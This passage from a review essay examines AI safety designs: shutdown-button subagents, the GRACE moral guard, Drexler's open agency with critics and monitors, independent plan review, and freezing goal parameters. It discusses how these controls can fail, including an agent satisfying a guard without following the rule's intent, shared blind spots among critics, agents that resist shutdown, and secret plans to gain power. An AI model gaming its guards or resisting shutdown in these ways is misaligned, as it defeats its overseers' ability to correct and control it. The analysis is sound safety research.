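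A longer job needs more subagents. If people can press the shutdown button at any of ten moments, the design needs 11 subagents, one for each possible time of the first press and one for no press. Extending the design to other instructions is much harder, because ten independent yes-or-no instructions have 1,024 possible combinations. If each combination had a subagent with an independent 1% chance of vetoing an action, the chance of none of them vetoing it would be about 1 in 30,000. The commenter who raised this problem thought the design might still work for a shutdown button.

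Some commenters doubted that the agent needed a separate shutdown goal. One suggested building an AI that does what its user means, including stopping on request. The reply was that a separate mechanism is less likely to fail at the same time as the rest of the system. Another commenter argued that Holtman had already solved MIRI's version of the problem in 2019. Wentworth thought Holtman's agent would build successors that resist shutdown. The commenter cited a simulation in which it did not, but they didn't settle the disagreement.

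The proposal starts with two subagents that have exactly the intended goals and planning assumptions. It addresses conflict between such subagents and attempts to influence the switch, but it does not explain how to train either subagent. A learned shutdown subagent might pursue a proxy, such as turning off the indicator light. A learned work subagent might notice that people really do press the button and start planning for that.

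### Separating moral rules from effective actions

A different approach checks every action against explicit rules. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, argue that agents usually combine moral limits and practical goals in one policy. This makes it hard for outsiders to see why the agent acted as it did, or to correct its moral judgement without changing everything else. Their alternative, GRACE, divides each decision into three steps:

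permitted types of action = Moral(observation)

proposed action = Decide(permitted types, observation)

final action = Guard(proposed action, permitted types, observation)

The moral module uses written rules to list the types of action the agent may take, such as reporting a danger. The decision-making module, which can be almost any existing agent, chooses a specific action that suits its own goal and appears to fit the list, such as calling a particular number. The guard then checks whether the action fits and can block it if it doesn't. A moral advisor outside the agent, such as a supervisor or a committee, points out mistakes and gives the reason that should have applied.

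Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary AI therapist. Its moral module starts with a rule to protect sensitive information and a higher-priority rule to follow the patient's stated wishes. A patient then writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The privacy rule applies because the patient's location is sensitive, and the other rule does not apply, so the agent keeps the location private and does nothing else. The advisor objects that the agent should have reported a foreseeable risk, so the moral module adds a rule to report such risks and ranks it above the privacy rule.

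In the next case, a patient sends the same message but asks the agent not to intervene. The reporting rule and the wishes rule now conflict, and neither has priority. The moral module permits either action and leaves the choice to the decision-making module, which might estimate how great the danger is. If that module decides to report the risk by phone, the guard checks that the number belongs to an emergency service.

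The example shows how GRACE can help people find a fault. When the advisor objects to an action, the moral module can check whether the action was on its list. If it was, the rules need correcting. Otherwise, the decision-making module chose a forbidden action and the guard failed to stop it. These failures would be much harder to distinguish in a single network.

The example also shows a weakness, because the module that the others are supposed to constrain makes the hardest choice. Suppose that module has learned to keep patients talking instead of helping them. It might follow the request not to intervene because reporting the danger would end the conversation. The guard would allow this, since the moral module has permitted it. The advisor could rank the two rules afterwards, but the agent would already have acted.

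GRACE requires good rules and a guard that can recognise when an action follows them, but it doesn't require the decision-making module to have good moral goals. Jahn and colleagues acknowledge that the guard's check may be only probabilistic. An agent might also learn to satisfy the guard without doing what the rule intended, for example by calling an emergency number and hanging up. Jahn and colleagues suggest that separate modules would make such failures easier to test for, but that isn't evidence that the guard would catch them.

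Blocking bad actions is also not enough when the agent has a duty to do something. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) gives the example of a robot that must carry a parcel over a narrow bridge. People cross the same bridge and sometimes fall into the water, where they will drown without help. A component that blocks unsafe actions can keep the robot from pushing someone off, but the robot has to learn how to rescue someone. Dargasz therefore proposes different components for prohibitions and duties.

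Dargasz built a prototype and tested it in simulated versions of this bridge. A moral judge told the agent when it had missed a reason to act, and the agent added the reason to its rules. In initial tests, the agent learned its obligations from this feedback and acted on them. A comparison with multi-objective reinforcement learning, which gives the agent separate rewards for moral and practical goals, also supported further work on the approach. But the judge in these tests was a program that followed rules, so the results are only weak evidence of how well the agent would learn from people who disagree or make mistakes.

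A fixed ranking of duties can also produce questionable decisions. If rescuing people ranks above not pushing them, the robot may push one person into the water to reach another. Dargasz considers this arguably justifiable, but discusses the framework's neglect of consequences and their probabilities. A ranking alone does not account for whether the robot is likely to save the second person or drown both people.

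These tests provide early evidence for the general approach but do not evaluate the full GRACE design. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues described an earlier version in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) and left its evaluation to future work. Jahn and colleagues mention proof-of-concept implementations for reinforcement learning and language models. They still plan to measure how much the moral checks reduce performance, how reliably the agent follows its rules in new situations, and how well it learns from real human supervisors.

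### Dividing up planning, evaluation and action

Planning can also be shared among many systems. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler proposes this for large tasks such as building a factory or developing a drug. People give a goal to several generative models, which produce competing plans. Other systems criticise and compare the plans, and separate agents carry out the chosen one in small steps, within a fixed budget and schedule. Independent monitors check the results and help people revise the plan.

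Drexler contrasts this with a single agent that keeps its goals and plans to itself and acts on them directly. Such an agent could make a secret plan to gain power. In an open agency, a planner has to describe its plan clearly enough for other systems to carry out, so critics can examine it first. Drexler allows for components that are imperfectly aligned, and the arrangement is meant to make this safer by limiting what any one failure can do.

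But the components must fail in different ways. Suppose three critics each miss 10% of dangerous plans. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of dangerous plans will get past all three. If they are copies of one AI model with the same blind spot, they may all miss the same 10%. Drexler specifies that his framework describes roles, and that one large AI model could in principle fill any or all of them. Dividing the roles therefore doesn't guarantee the diversity that much of the safety depends on.

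A commenter questioned how much control people gain by choosing among finished plans. Picking one plan from N supplies at most log₂ N bits of information about what they want. Even a choice among four billion plans supplies only about 32 bits, or four bytes, while a serious plan contains thousands of bytes, so most of its content comes from the planner. The commenter suggested repeatedly generating two plans and asking which is better, which would supply about two billion bits if four billion plans were compared in pairs. This is a good argument against relying on selection to shape a plan in detail, but a critic needs very little information to reject an obviously dangerous plan.

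The best-known objection to such designs is that aligned components may not form an aligned system. One commenter compared an open agency to a corporation that does harm even though its employees are good people. Competition for larger budgets could similarly distort the system's decisions, even if no component lies. Large organisations can also strongly resist changes to their goals, so dividing an agent into parts doesn't necessarily make it easier to correct.

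One reply was that records of each component's work would create pressure towards alignment, since people would stop using a model they caught cheating. The person who raised the budget problem answered that this was about whether individual models are honest, which the objection had already assumed. The experiments by Shen and colleagues support the objection, but their teams of language models lacked the independent critics and monitors that Drexler recommends, so the experiments don't show how much these would help.

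A commenter also argued that Drexler's comparison is unfair to single agents, because designers could give them budgets, deadlines and plans that people can read too. If so, some of the claimed benefits come from those controls and not from dividing up the work. Separating the planner from the agents that act adds another check if those agents can refuse a bad plan.

Language-model agents can include a cheaper version of this check. *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment* proposes giving each plan to a fresh copy of the model, which has not seen the earlier discussion, and asking how the plan might fail or what its worst side effect could be. A fresh copy is less likely to repeat the planner's reasoning, but it may miss the same problems. Developers may also weaken the review if it costs too much or rejects too many plans. The paper concludes that internal review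 alone is not reliable enough to let an agent run unsupervised.

### Freezing a goal while abilities grow

Another possibility is to protect a good goal from later training. The *Introduction* to a research project on modularity, which began at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, describes how this might work. Researchers would train an agent while it was still too weak to cause serious harm or deceive them, then find and freeze the parameters that represented its goal or its subagents' goals. As the agent became more capable, training would change only the remaining parameters and favour agents that kept using the frozen goal. The project team "highly doubt" that this would work, and offer it only to explain why they study modularity.

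Researchers would need to find all the relevant parameters. They have not done this even for the maze-solving network, which had ways of tracking the cheese that Mini and colleagues could not locate. To make goals easier to find, the project team suggests training an agent on many different objectives that all require the same navigation skills, in the hope that it would develop one replaceable "goal module". Such an agent would resemble the single navigator with stored destinations, so freezing the module would preserve a destination, not a complete subagent.

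Even if researchers found every relevant parameter, freezing them might not preserve the goal, because their meaning depends on the rest of the network. Suppose the warehouse robot scores each location by

score = g₁h₁ + g₂h₂

where h₁ and h₂ are numbers that the network calculates about the location, and g₁ and g₂ are the frozen parameters. If g₁ is 1, g₂ is 0 and h₁ measures closeness to the charging dock, the robot goes to the dock. Further training might change h₁ so that it measures closeness to any wall. The robot would then head for walls, although g₁ and g₂ had not changed. Freezing h₁ as well would prevent this, but it would also stop the robot from learning to recognise new docks.

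The network could also develop a second goal elsewhere and stop using the frozen one. The project team does not yet know how to prevent this, but hopes that a better understanding of training would let researchers do so.

A commenter doubted that freezing would affect inner alignment, because an early agent with a goal that will lead to good behaviour in new conditions might keep that goal during further training anyway. The reply was that an agent must understand its training quite well to protect its goal, and the plan deliberately starts with an agent too simple to do so. This is a reasonable case for protecting the goal from outside, but it does not help researchers choose the right goal to freeze. If the weak agent had learned to seek the dock's rubber floor instead of a charge, freezing would preserve that goal just as well.
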